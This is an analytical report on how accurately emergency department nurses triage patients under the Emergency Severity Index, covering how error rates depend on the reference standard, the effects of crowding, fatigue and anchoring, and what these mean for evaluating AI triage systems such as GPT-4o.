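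The team applied the program to 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 at 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in California. It classified 32.2 percent of visits as mistriaged, with 3.3 percent undertriaged and 28.9 percent overtriaged. Many of these errors were small. The researchers separately counted "meaningful" errors, such as a level 3 patient who needed a critical intervention or one who went home without using any resources. Meaningful undertriage affected 1.1 percent of all visits, and meaningful overtriage affected 7.0 percent.

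However, nurses had put only 65.9 percent of the patients who had a critical intervention at level 1 or 2. They had put some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4, and some patients in septic shock at level 3. The overall undertriage rate was low even though nurses missed a third of the critically ill, because such patients are rare. The published figures imply that only about 3 percent of visits involved a critical intervention.

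### Why the direction of error reverses

Part of the difference comes from the mix of patients. Twelve of the 30 Swiss cases were level 1 or 2, where nurses mostly undertriage, but only 18 percent of the Californian patients received those levels. Applying the Swiss error rates at each level to the Californian mix gives about 19 percent undertriage and 13 percent overtriage. The calculation is rough because it treats the levels the Californian nurses assigned as correct, but it suggests that a realistic mix of patients would narrow the gap without reversing it.

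The rest comes from what each standard counts as an error, especially at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The answer key follows the handbook, which places a patient at level 2 if the situation looks high-risk on arrival. If Mrs. Doyle mentions her chills and back pain and the nurse still chooses level 3, that is undertriage by the handbook. But if she then has several tests, receives antibiotics and recovers on an ordinary ward without a critical intervention, the Californian program counts her as correctly triaged. Undertriage of patients in severe pain can go uncounted in the same way. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, which doesn't threaten life but shouldn't wait.

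Judging triage by outcomes also inflates the measured rate of overtriage, because outcomes reflect facts that no nurse could know at triage. A nurse may reasonably expect a patient to need a blood test and an X-ray, and choose level 3. If the blood test makes the X-ray unnecessary and the doctor cancels it, the program records overtriage. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes perfect knowledge of the patient's needs at triage. They also cite evidence that emergency doctors' use of resources can differ two-fold, so whether a triage decision counts as correct could depend on which doctor is on shift.

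Some of the apparent overtriage may come from missing data. The records did not consistently show stitches, urinary catheters or specialist consultations, so the program ignored them. Stitches count as one resource, so a patient who needed only stitches for a cut hand would correctly receive level 4. The program would count no resources and classify the patient as overtriaged. The published figures imply that roughly a third of all overtriage consisted of level 4 patients with no recorded resources, though they don't show how many of these patients had stitches. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Sax and others, 2024) examined more than a million children's visits and found that nurses triaged only 34.1 percent of the children correctly and overtriaged 58.5 percent, according to the medical news outlet MDedge. MDedge also reported that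 an editorial on the study raised the same concern about missing data, warning that leaving out common procedures might bias the method toward overtriage.

Other features of the method hide undertriage. If a level 2 patient needs a ventilator but waits 70 minutes for it, the intervention falls outside the first hour and the program counts the triage as correct. The study also left out patients who left before a clinician saw them. A triage level can also influence the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the level affects which resources doctors use and whether they admit the patient. A patient may have more tests partly because she was assigned level 2, and those tests then make the level look right.

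If the standard matters more than the written format, undertriage should also be more common than overtriage when researchers apply the handbook to real patients. *Exploring the Relationship among Nurse-Specific Factors and Triage Accuracy*, a doctoral dissertation (Suamchaiyaphum, 2026), applied it to the records of 100 emergency patients. The nurses chose the correct level for 67 percent of patients, rated 25 percent as less urgent than they were and rated 8 percent as more urgent. The sample is small, but these figures are close to the Swiss result after adjustment for the Californian patient mix.

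Hinson and colleagues used a standard that falls between the handbook and the outcome. At a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, the treating doctor assigned each patient a second ESI level at the end of the visit, knowing what had happened. The researchers grouped the levels into high urgency (1 and 2), moderate (3) and low (4 and 5), and found that the nurse's group was wrong in 16,426 of 96,071 visits, or 17.1 percent. Their rates for each group imply nearly equal amounts of undertriage and overtriage. Grouping the levels lowers the error rate, because confusing level 4 with level 5 doesn't count as an error. The doctors' levels seem informative, since undertriaged patients had more admissions and critical outcomes than correctly triaged patients in the same group.

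| Reference standard | Study | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, written cases | Mistry and colleagues | 59.2% | 27.6% | 13.2% |
| Answer key, written cases | Jordi and colleagues | 59.6% | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| Handbook applied to real records | Suamchaiyaphum | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Doctor's level after the visit, three groups | Hinson and colleagues | 82.9% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
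| Interventions and resources used | Sax and colleagues | 67.8% | 3.3% | 28.9% |

Measuring triage against a narrower outcome can shift the errors even further toward overtriage. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and counted them as truly urgent if they were admitted to a critical care unit. By that standard, the ESI produced 65.5 percent overtriage and 1.3 percent undertriage. But chest pain needs quick attention because it might be a heart attack, so a nurse who assigns level 2 has followed the scale correctly even if the patient's tests later come back clear.

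Nurses tend to score higher when an expert reviews their triage decisions than when the decisions are checked against an answer key. Jordi and colleagues cite studies in which an expert rechecked real triage decisions and found 77 to 94 percent of them accurate. However, the expert in such reviews may depend on the nurse's notes.

### How much error varies between hospitals and patients

Among the 21 Californian departments, the undertriage rate varied 3.0-fold and the overtriage rate 2.5-fold, even though all belonged to one organisation and used the same version of the same scale. Differences in nurses' skill probably explain only part of this. The departments also had different patients, and doctors in some departments may have ordered tests more freely than doctors in others.

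*Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems, excluding studies based on written cases. The most common reference standard was hospital admission, used in 47 studies, followed by length of stay in the emergency department (27) and resource use (14). Only 13 studies used admission to intensive care, 12 used death in the emergency department and 9 used expert opinion. Hospital admission is easy to count but is a weak sign of urgency, because a patient with a dislocated joint needs quick treatment and usually goes home.

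The sensitivity of triage for intensive care admission ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 in adults and from 0.71 to 0.93 in children. Results varied too much for Zachariasse and colleagues to calculate an average, and two-thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The person who collected the outcomes often knew the triage level.

More recent work hasn't settled which scale makes the fewest errors. Van Wegen and colleagues (2025), in *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, compared the ESI, the Manchester system and the Netherlands Triage Standard over 696,518 Dutch visits. They suggest that the ESI may carry the lowest risk of undertriage. In the least urgent group, they report in-hospital mortality of 0.8 percent for the ESI, 6.3 percent for Manchester and 12.4 percent for the Netherlands standard. These figures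 seem to be the share of each system's deaths that occurred in that group, since it is hard to believe that one in eight of the least urgent patients died. If so, part of the gap comes from the size of the group, which held 12.9 percent of ESI patients but 39.0 percent of patients on the Netherlands standard. Only one hospital in the study used the ESI, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of the scale from that of the hospital.

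The same level can also carry a different risk for different patients. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level-Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analyzed 418,025 stays at one US academic hospital and looked for in-hospital death or intensive care within 24 hours. The C statistic is the probability that a patient with such an outcome had a more urgent level than a patient without one, counting ties as half. It was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over. The older patients had nearly twice the risk expected for younger adults with the same mix of triage levels. In California, the risk of undertriage was 30 percent higher for patients who took insulin or a sulfonylurea, another drug that lowers blood sugar, and about 37 percent higher after a recent stay in intensive care. Software could flag either fact from existing records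 before the nurse asks any questions.

### The human baseline

An AI system could have an error rate similar to the nurses' and still be useless. Suppose a program had given level 3 to every Californian patient. By the study's definitions, it would have undertriaged about 3 percent of patients, about as many as the nurses did, and overtriaged about 37 percent. Its total error rate would have been about 40 percent, compared with the nurses' 32.2 percent, even though it would not have marked any critically ill patient as urgent.

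A better baseline uses both sensitivity and specificity, which is the share of patients without critical illness whom triage keeps out of the urgent levels. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of adults from a set of 27 covering 510,777 patients. For intensive care admission, sensitivity was 81.5 percent and specificity 81.7 percent. For death within a short period, they were 81.8 and 70.5 percent. So nurses using the index miss about one in five of the patients who turn out to be critically ill. That estimate is very uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for sensitivity to intensive care admission runs from 65.2 to 91.2 percent, and individual studies ranged from 55 to 100 percent.

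The Californian nurses had a much lower sensitivity, 65.9 percent at a specificity of 83.4 percent, but the study used a broader definition of critical illness. About 12,000 of the undertriaged level 3 patients counted as critical because they received concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution for low blood sugar. The researchers could not fully rule out that some of them were well on arrival and became ill while waiting. Of the patients who had a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, the nurses had put 85.9 percent at level 1 or 2. An AI system with a sensitivity of 80 percent would therefore do better than these nurses under the broader definition but worse under the narrower one.

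The fairest comparison would test the AI and the nurses on the same patients, by the same standard and at the same specificity. Because departments differ so much, a hospital should measure its own nurses and not rely on a published average. It also shouldn't treat the nurse's triage level as the correct answer, because a system that copied nurses perfectly would copy their errors. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, an evaluation of an AI triage system, checks triage levels against both a consensus of expert nurses and patients' later outcomes, and describes both as imperfect proxies for severity. Using both is sensible because the consensus can capture pain and apparent risk, while outcomes can expose mistakes the experts share. Judging by outcomes still tends to favor the nurses, because their triage levels influenced the care patients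 received.

The human error rate can also change. *Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale*, a hospital audit, reports that correct triage rose from 73.8 to 90.6 percent after targeted education and changes to the department's systems. A before-and-after audit can't show how much of the rise the training caused, and the one-day course that Howlett and Atkinson studied left agreement unchanged. But a hospital that compares new software with nurses who haven't had such training may credit the software with a gain that training could have achieved.

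Nearly all of the large ESI studies also predate version 5, which came out in 2023. The Emergency Nurses Association describes the algorithm as "fundamentally unchanged", with clearer wording, so a big change in accuracy seems unlikely. No large study of version 5's accuracy seems to have appeared yet.

It is also unclear how much harm the errors cause. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) studied the same 21 Californian departments in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*. They found that undertriaged high-urgency patients received care 8 minutes later than correctly triaged ones, and that overtriaged low-urgency patients stayed in the department 42 minutes longer than correctly triaged low-urgency patients. An average delay of 8 minutes is small, perhaps because other staff often notice a sick patient whom triage missed, but a few patients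 could have waited much longer. An AI system that prevented undertriage might therefore save less time than one would expect from the error rates, with most of the benefit going to those few patients.

A Swiss project may provide a better baseline. Sibilio and colleagues plan to have trained experts watch live triage in seven emergency departments and record the correct level and the reason for any error. They scheduled the observations for October 2026 to June 2027 and expect final results in 2029. The experts will see the patient and use only information available at the time, which avoids the main problems with written cases and outcomes. However, like the second nurse in the Vancouver study, they can't ask questions that the triage nurse left out.

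## Does triage get worse when the department is crowded or the nurse is tired?

The error rates in the previous section are averages over quiet and crowded periods. Crowding means that a department has more patients than its staff and beds can promptly treat. The evidence that it makes triage worse is mixed. Nurses do seem to assign different levels when a department is crowded, but few studies have checked whether those levels are less accurate, and most of these found little or no effect. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists "decreased quality due to overwhelming patient arrivals" among the problems with human triage.

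### More patients, more urgent levels

*The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* analyzed 65,065 visits to a teaching hospital in the southeastern United States. The researchers measured crowding as the number of patients in beds and in the waiting room when each new patient arrived. They grouped the ESI levels into high urgency (1 and 2), medium (3) and low (4 and 5), and adjusted for age, sex, race and chief complaint. Each extra patient in the department raised the odds of a high-urgency level by 1.1%.

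The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An increase of 1.1 percent sounds negligible, but it compounds with every extra patient. The department held 25 patients at the 10th percentile and 70 at the 90th, a difference of 45:

1.011^45 ≈ 1.64

Suppose 14 percent of patients receive level 1 or 2 when 25 people are present. The odds are 0.14 / 0.86, or 0.163. Multiplying by 1.64, the odds ratio for 45 more patients, gives 0.267, which is a probability of 21 percent. The uncertainty also compounds, so the 95 percent interval of 1.009 to 1.012 for one patient becomes roughly 1.50 to 1.71 for 45. The researchers calculated a similar change for one common group, white women aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain. The women's probability of a high-urgency level rose by about half between a quiet and a crowded department, and their probability of a low-urgency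 level fell by about a quarter.

This shift could happen even if nurses made no extra mistakes. Patients who arrive at busy hours may be sicker in ways that the adjustment missed, since the model left out vital signs and the time of day and grouped all but the 45 most common complaints into one category. The researchers also removed patients who walked out, so if people with minor problems leave more often on crowded nights, the remaining patients will look more urgent. This can explain only a little of the shift, because the researchers removed just 3 percent of records for all reasons combined.

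Nurses may also upgrade patients on purpose, because someone who can safely wait 20 minutes can't necessarily wait three hours. A nurse who takes the queue into account is arguably triaging well. Even if nurses just become more cautious, accuracy could improve. Measured against the ESI answer key, they undertriage about twice as often as they overtriage, so rating patients as more urgent overall would correct some errors while creating others.

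We can't use hospital admissions to tell which explanation is right, because crowding changes them as well. In the same data, after adjustment for triage level, each extra patient in the department multiplied the odds of admission by 1.007, so 45 extra patients multiplied them by about 1.37. The researchers suggest that busy doctors admit borderline patients because arranging a safe discharge takes time and thought, but sicker patients would produce the same pattern. Either way, anyone who used admission as the reference standard would count some of the extra level 2 decisions as correct only because doctors were admitting more people.

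### Studies that tested accuracy or its consequences

The researchers knew of only one earlier study of crowding and triage levels, from an Australian hospital, and it found no relation. That study classed a weekday as busy if the department had more than 140 visits. This measure ignored changes in crowding within a day and differences between days on the same side of the cutoff, so it could easily have missed an effect as gradual as the one in the American study.

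Moon, Shim and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy directly in *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*. Three expert triage nurses reviewed records from 20 random days at two South Korean emergency departments and decided which level each patient should have received. They disagreed with the original triage nurse on 186 of 1,267 patients (14.7 percent), of whom 131 had been undertriaged and 55 overtriaged. An average of 7.35 patients an hour were arriving when nurses made an error and 7.55 when they didn't. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if crowding caused errors, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The published figures imply that arrivals were at most about 0.3 patients an hour higher when nurses made an error, so arrivals probably had no strong effect on accuracy at these hospitals.

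Arrivals are an imperfect measure of crowding, however, because a department can be full on a slow evening if its patients are waiting for beds on the wards. Moon and colleagues also excluded 91 records that were too incomplete to judge and 63 in which triage took half an hour or more. If crowding harms triage, the harm is likely to appear in records like these.

The experts mostly attributed the errors to how nurses applied the scale. The two most common causes were misusing the pain score (64 cases) and misjudging symptoms (47 cases), and a nurse could make either mistake in an empty department. In one pain score case, a nurse gave level 2 to a 56-year-old woman with abdominal pain, stable vital signs and a pain score of 6, although the Korean scale assigns level 3 to this kind of pain when the score is between 4 and 7. In one case of misjudged symptoms, a nurse gave level 3 to a 70-year-old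 man who was sweating and nauseous, with vague chest discomfort that he scored as 1 out of 10. The experts suspected a heart problem and wanted a doctor to see him within ten minutes.

An Italian study found fewer triage errors for some patients when the department was crowded. *Five Level Triage vs. Four Level Triage in a Quaternary Emergency Department* (Savioli, Ceresa and colleagues, 2023) examined 423,257 visits to a hospital in Pavia. It looked at boarding, when a patient stays in the emergency department after a doctor has decided to admit them, and at exit block, defined as more than eight hours in the department before admission. Among low-priority patients, both were associated with much less overtriage and slightly less undertriage. At the two most urgent levels, undertriage also fell, but overtriage rose with exit block. Savioli and colleagues suggest that nurses pay closer attention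 when the department is crowded, that long waits give them more chances to reassess patients, and that under heavy pressure they prefer overtriage to undertriage.

These results are weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. In the published comparison of waiting times, the groups with and without boarding add up to 76,302 patients, exactly the number the hospital admitted or transferred. Boarding therefore seems to describe what happened to each patient after triage, not how full the department was when the nurse triaged them. The yearly figures also conflict with these results. In the area for sicker patients, undertriage rose from 1.24 percent in 2018 to 1.79 percent in 2020 as boarding and exit block increased, although a reorganization and the COVID-19 pandemic also affected those years.

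A newer study, from Finland, found some evidence of harm. The triage team at Tampere University Hospital can send patients home or to another clinic, and did so with 15,910 people in 2023 and 2024. If crowding makes these decisions worse, more of the patients sent away at busy times should come back. In *The effect of emergency department occupancy on the revisitation rate*, Ylä-Mattila, Eidstø and colleagues (2025) found that 8.3 percent of patients returned within a week if they were sent away when the department had fewer than 40 patients, compared with 9.4 percent when it had more than 67. This difference of about one return per 100 patients could be chance, but after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and shift, the odds of returning were 1.29 times as high in the most crowded quarter, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.57.

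Coming back doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, since some patients may have failed to get an appointment elsewhere. Admission after a return visit is a better sign of a serious mistake. Ylä-Mattila and colleagues found no association between crowding and such admissions, but only 225 patients were admitted this way, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.31 with an interval from 0.82 to 2.10. The study was too small to tell whether crowding led the team to send away seriously ill people more often.

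The Swiss project that Sibilio and colleagues are running may give a clearer answer. It will compare the errors experts observe during live triage with the number of patients per treatment space and with each nurse's training and experience.

### Levels chosen to keep patients moving

Nurses may also use triage levels to manage the queue. Relias Media's *A Deeper Exploration of How ED Nurses Triage* describes focus groups that Lisa Wolf, a research director at the Emergency Nurses Association, and her colleagues held with 26 US emergency nurses. According to Wolf, the nurses "triaged the emergency department to facilitate flow" instead of giving each patient an accurate level. The nurses also said that "quick look" triage, in which they choose a level without taking vital signs, was widespread. An earlier observational study, from 2010, found that levels depended on how many patients were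 in the department and which providers were working that shift.

Suppose a nurse thinks Mrs. Doyle is a level 3, but the main treatment area is full and a room for minor problems is free. If the nurse records level 4, a doctor may see Mrs. Doyle in 20 minutes instead of three hours. This probably helps her, but the record now shows her as less urgent than the nurse thought she was. On another night, the same nurse might record level 2 to get a worrying patient ahead of a long line of level 3s. Choosing levels to manage patient flow can therefore push them in either direction, and an average over many patients could hide the changes.

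Focus groups with 26 nurses can't show how common this is, and they didn't measure triage accuracy. *Assessments Under Pressure*, based on interviews with triage nurses in the United Kingdom, also describes heavy pressure and an emotional toll, but it too reports the nurses' perceptions.

Nurses can also manage the queue by changing where they send patients, without changing the triage level. In *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination*, O'Connor, Gatien and colleagues (2014) reviewed 500 level 2 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath at two Ottawa emergency departments, all of whom eventually went home. When there were more than 1.5 patients per bed, nurses sent 25.0 percent of them to the area without heart monitors, compared with 16.3 percent at other times. O'Connor and colleagues think the nurses may have assumed that a doctor would see these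 patients sooner in the unmonitored area, but under crowded conditions the average wait was 132 minutes there and 99 minutes in the monitored area. The Canadian target for level 2 is 15 minutes.

In this pilot study, patients who came during crowding didn't return more often than the others (9.3 percent compared with 12.1 percent). But the study had too few patients to detect a modest difference, and it excluded patients the hospital admitted, so it would have missed the worst outcomes. It also couldn't show whether crowding changes triage levels, because every patient had the same level. It does show that crowding can delay care even when the triage level is right.

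### Tired nurses

In *Measuring Fatigue in Triage*, McMahon, Hudson and colleagues (2017) asked 28 nurses at a US hospital to rate their fatigue every two hours. Average scores rose by 64.4 to 75.2 percent over a 12-hour triage shift, with the largest percentage increase between the fourth and eighth hours. These percentages are hard to interpret without the scores themselves. An increase from 2 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale is 70 percent, but it would leave the nurse in the less tired half of the scale. McMahon and colleagues didn't measure triage accuracy, which they left to later research.

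The largest studies of tiredness and triage decisions come from telephone services, where nurses handle one call after another and a computer logs the times, but their results conflict. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses in Scotland. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day rose by 5.5 percent with each call since the nurse's last break. They rose by 49 percent on average from just after one break to just before the next. The researchers interpreted this as decision fatigue, a drift toward easier and safer choices as mental effort accumulates. Time since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

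Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in Sweden, reported in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Their best comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and nurses on the afternoon shift 0.6 hours, but both took calls from the same pool of patients in a nearly random order. If tiredness makes nurses more cautious, the morning shift should have given higher urgency ratings.

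The morning nurses rated calls only 0.07 points more urgent on a five-point scale, and the data are compatible with a difference of at most about 0.15. In a second comparison, nurses gave slightly lower ratings just before a break than just after it. This is the opposite of the Scottish pattern, though the difference could also be chance. Tired nurses did not clearly default more often to their own usual rating for a type of complaint.

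Andersson and colleagues report that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had one. That figure overstates the evidence because it depends on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible in advance, and their model allowed for effects of ten points or more on a scale that spans only four. Under that assumption, almost any small difference would count as evidence of no effect. The small size of the estimated difference is a better reason to doubt that fatigue matters much here. The nurses also had decision-support software, which may have kept their ratings steady.

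Researchers still disagree about whether decision fatigue is real. *Lengthy shifts and decision fatigue in out-of-hours primary care* (Maier, Lawrie and colleagues, 2025) says that large studies have observed it repeatedly. Neither the Scottish nor the Swedish researchers checked whether the nurses' decisions were correct. Even the Scottish result therefore doesn't show that tired nurses make more mistakes, because a same-day referral may be what the caller needs.

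### Night shifts and experience

Comparing day with night can be a misleading way to measure the effect of fatigue. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 percent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this difference has more to do with who calls at night and which clinics are open than with fatigue.

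The same problem affects most studies of accuracy by time of day:

- In Turkey, Biskin Cetin, Eray and colleagues (2020), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of nurse triage in tertiary care emergency departments*, used a computer script to judge 7,705 triage decisions by outcomes and resources used. Nurses were right 59.5 percent of the time during the day, 57.9 percent in the evening and 62.1 percent at night. The evening was the busiest shift and the night the quietest, which fits the idea that crowding hurts accuracy but not the idea that night work does. The differences are small, and doctors may also order fewer tests at night, which would change the standard.
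- In England, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* looked for possible undertriage by telephone, including low-urgency callers who were in hospital within 24 hours. By that measure, the odds of undertriage were 1.71 times as high for calls between midnight and six in the morning. But differences between individual clinicians were much larger, with a 16-fold range in the odds across the middle 95 percent of them.
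- In Norway, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* found a link between late-night admission and undertriage in Trondheim but not in Bergen.
- In the Finnish study, 7.4 percent of the patients sent away on the day shift came back within a week, compared with 8.7 percent in the evening and 10.2 percent at night. (The published odds ratios for evening and night appear to have switched places.) Ylä-Mattila and colleagues suggest that nurses sent some night-time patients to primary care when they actually needed hospital tests. The shift had no clear association with admission after a return visit.

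The Pavia hospital also lengthened its shifts for doctors and nurses from 7 to 12 hours in 2019. Undertriage in the area for sicker patients was 1.24 percent in 2018 and 1.29 percent in 2019. Other changes happened at the same time, but the longer shifts evidently didn't cause a large rise.

Experience might protect nurses against pressure, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is also mixed. In the Turkish study, nurses with less than a year of triage experience were right 54.8 percent of the time, and those with at least five years were right 61.8 percent of the time. But Biskin Cetin and colleagues divided only 19 triage nurses into five groups, so one or two unusually good or bad nurses could account for much of the difference. *The effect of emergency department nurse experience on triage decision making* (2022), based on 18,321 records from a large hospital, found that less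 experienced nurses recognized more of the high-urgency patients than experienced nurses did, but also overtriaged more of the others. If that is typical, experience mainly makes nurses less cautious, and a hospital that assigns its most senior nurse to triage on a crowded night may get a faster queue but more undertriage.

### How crowding reaches software

The evidence that fatigue makes nurses less accurate is weak, so a hospital has little reason to expect a large gain just because an AI triage agent doesn't get tired. The agent can also apply a written rule the same way at any hour, which would help with errors like the misused pain scores that made up about a third of mistriage in the Korean study.

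Crowding can still worsen the information the software receives. Software that calculates a risk score or reads notes depends on what a nurse has recorded, and nurses at the overcrowded Turkish hospital spent only about a minute and a half on each patient. In the English telephone study, the odds of possible undertriage were 1.66 times as high for calls shorter than five minutes as for calls of 10 to 15 minutes.

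A missing vital sign can also mean different things depending on how crowded the department is. When it is quiet, a nurse might skip the temperature only for patients who look well, so a model trained on those records could learn that a missing temperature is a good sign. If the nurse then skips it for everyone on a crowded night because there is no time, the model would treat a feverish patient's missing temperature as reassuring. An interviewing agent could avoid part of this problem because it can talk to many patients at once without rushing, but someone would still have to take the vital signs.

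Crowding also affects the triage levels a model learns from. Suppose the hospital in the southeastern United States trained a model to predict its nurses' triage levels. If the model's inputs don't include how full the department is, it will learn an average of how the nurses triage when the department is quiet and when it is crowded. If they do, it will learn to assign more urgent levels when the department is full, whether or not the patients are sicker. And if a nurse gave some patients level 4 because a room was free, the model will learn only that patients with those symptoms were level 4.

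A model trained on outcomes such as admissions and tests, instead of the nurses' triage levels, would still be affected by crowding. Doctors at the same hospital admitted more patients when it was full. In Ottawa, nurses sent more patients to the unmonitored area during crowding, and 67 percent of patients there had a blood count, compared with 99 percent in the monitored area. A model trained to predict tests would therefore partly learn which area had free beds.

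### What tests with incomplete records show

Lee and colleagues tested language models on missing data and on distribution shift, where patients or practices differ from those in the training data. They used two sets of real records. The first came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of US emergency visits, with 10,000 patients from 2014 to 2016 for training and 1,000 from 2017 to 2019 for testing. They sampled these patients to include incomplete records. The second was the Korean data from Moon and colleagues, with one hospital's patients for training and the other's for testing.

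They compared GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with two conventional methods, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. GPT-4o received only instructions in one version, and in another it also received data on 40 similar patients from the training set, including their levels. The table gives quadratic kappa and exact agreement with the reference level.

| Method | Korean records: agreement | Korean records: kappa | US records: agreement | US records: kappa |
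|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.2% | 0.37 | 56.4% | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 34.2% | 0.06 | 21.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 52.0% | 0.60 | 56.8% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar patients | 71.8% | 0.67 | 67.8% | 0.65 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than conventional methods. GPT-4o with similar patients clearly did best of these four, but a robust model is one that loses little accuracy when conditions get worse, and the published scores don't measure that loss. They combine complete and incomplete records, so they don't show how much less accurate any of the models was when a pulse or temperature was missing. The Korean test has no matching score for new patients at the training hospital, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost in the move between hospitals either. That move doesn't apply to GPT-4o with instructions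 only, because nobody had trained it on the first hospital's records.

The conventional methods were also a weak comparison. Lee and colleagues ran them with default settings, and XGBoost scored 21.0 percent on the US records, about the same as picking one of the five levels at random. Given only instructions, GPT-4o matched the US nurses' levels barely more often than logistic regression did, and its errors were about as large. Its kappa was higher only because more disagreement was expected by chance, probably because GPT-4o used more of the scale while logistic regression put most patients in the middle.

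Given only instructions, GPT-4o chose the right level for 78.7 percent of the teaching cases in the ESI handbook, far more than in either set of real records. Missing information in the records probably explains some of this gap, because the handbook describes each patient in full. The handbook also has clear official answers, whereas the reference level in the US records is the one the nurse chose. Those labels are imperfect, which limits how high any model can score.

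Showing the model similar patients improved its results in the US records, but some of the improvement may come from copying the hospital's triage habits, including any that nurses developed under crowding. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because exact agreement rose even more in the Korean records, where experts had set the levels.

A more direct test would be to start with complete records, delete the vital signs that nurses tend to skip on crowded nights, and measure how often the model's triage level changes and in which direction. A hospital could then compare those results with the model's errors on live patients at different levels of crowding.

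## How do first impressions and earlier notes anchor nurses, doctors and language models?

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information and adjusting too little to what comes later. Triage creates many chances for it, because almost everyone who deals with a patient starts from what someone else has said or written. The nurse starts from the patient's complaint, the doctor from the nurse's note, and software may start from either. There is good evidence that the triage note influences doctors, but much less evidence that nurses anchor. Language models make poor use of what patients say after the first few exchanges, though "anchoring" may not be the best name for this.

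### A diagnosis in the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 visits by patients with heart failure who came to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung, which is dangerous and needs different tests. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. In 4.1 percent of visits, this note mentioned heart failure, for instance "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB".

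The table compares the two groups after adjustment for age, other illnesses, risk factors for clots and the individual doctor.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 min | 74.9 min |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
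| Clot found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure, although clots turned out to be about equally common whether or not the note mentioned it.

The nurses didn't choose these words at random. Patients whose note mentioned heart failure had lived with it longer and had more hospital stays for it in the past year. They were also less likely to have recent cancer, a previous clot, a fast pulse or low oxygen. A doctor who knew this could reasonably worry less about a clot, whatever the note said. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results in a smaller sample of closely matched patients. Their best answer is the last row of the table, because fewer of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure should have turned out to have clots if their risk was really lower.

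That answer is good but not conclusive. The 4,400 or so labelled visits included only about 50 clots, so the data are compatible with a clot rate anywhere from a fifth lower to a third higher than in the other group. Ly and colleagues also assume that any clot found within 30 days was already there during the visit. Some may have formed later, perhaps in patients lying in a hospital bed with severe heart failure, which would hide a lower risk on arrival. If doctors demanded stronger signs before testing labelled patients, those tests should have found clots more often than tests on other patients. Before adjustment, they found clots less often, but only about two labelled patients had a clot diagnosed in the emergency department, so this is weak evidence either way.

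Even if the label fully explains the difference of 0.15 percentage points, it delayed only about seven diagnoses among the 4,400 patients. Most clots in both groups were found only after the patient had left the emergency department, so doctors often missed them even when the note didn't include the label.

It is also not certain that the nurse's words caused the effect. A patient who tells the nurse "my heart failure is acting up" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may be responding to the patient. Ly and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They suggest giving doctors the symptoms instead of a diagnosis, which would make sense in either case. Mrs. Doyle's note would then say "burning urine, back pain, chills" instead of "urinary infection", which is shorter and probably correct but leaves out the symptoms that suggest sepsis. Labels that stigmatize a patient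 could influence a doctor in a similar way.

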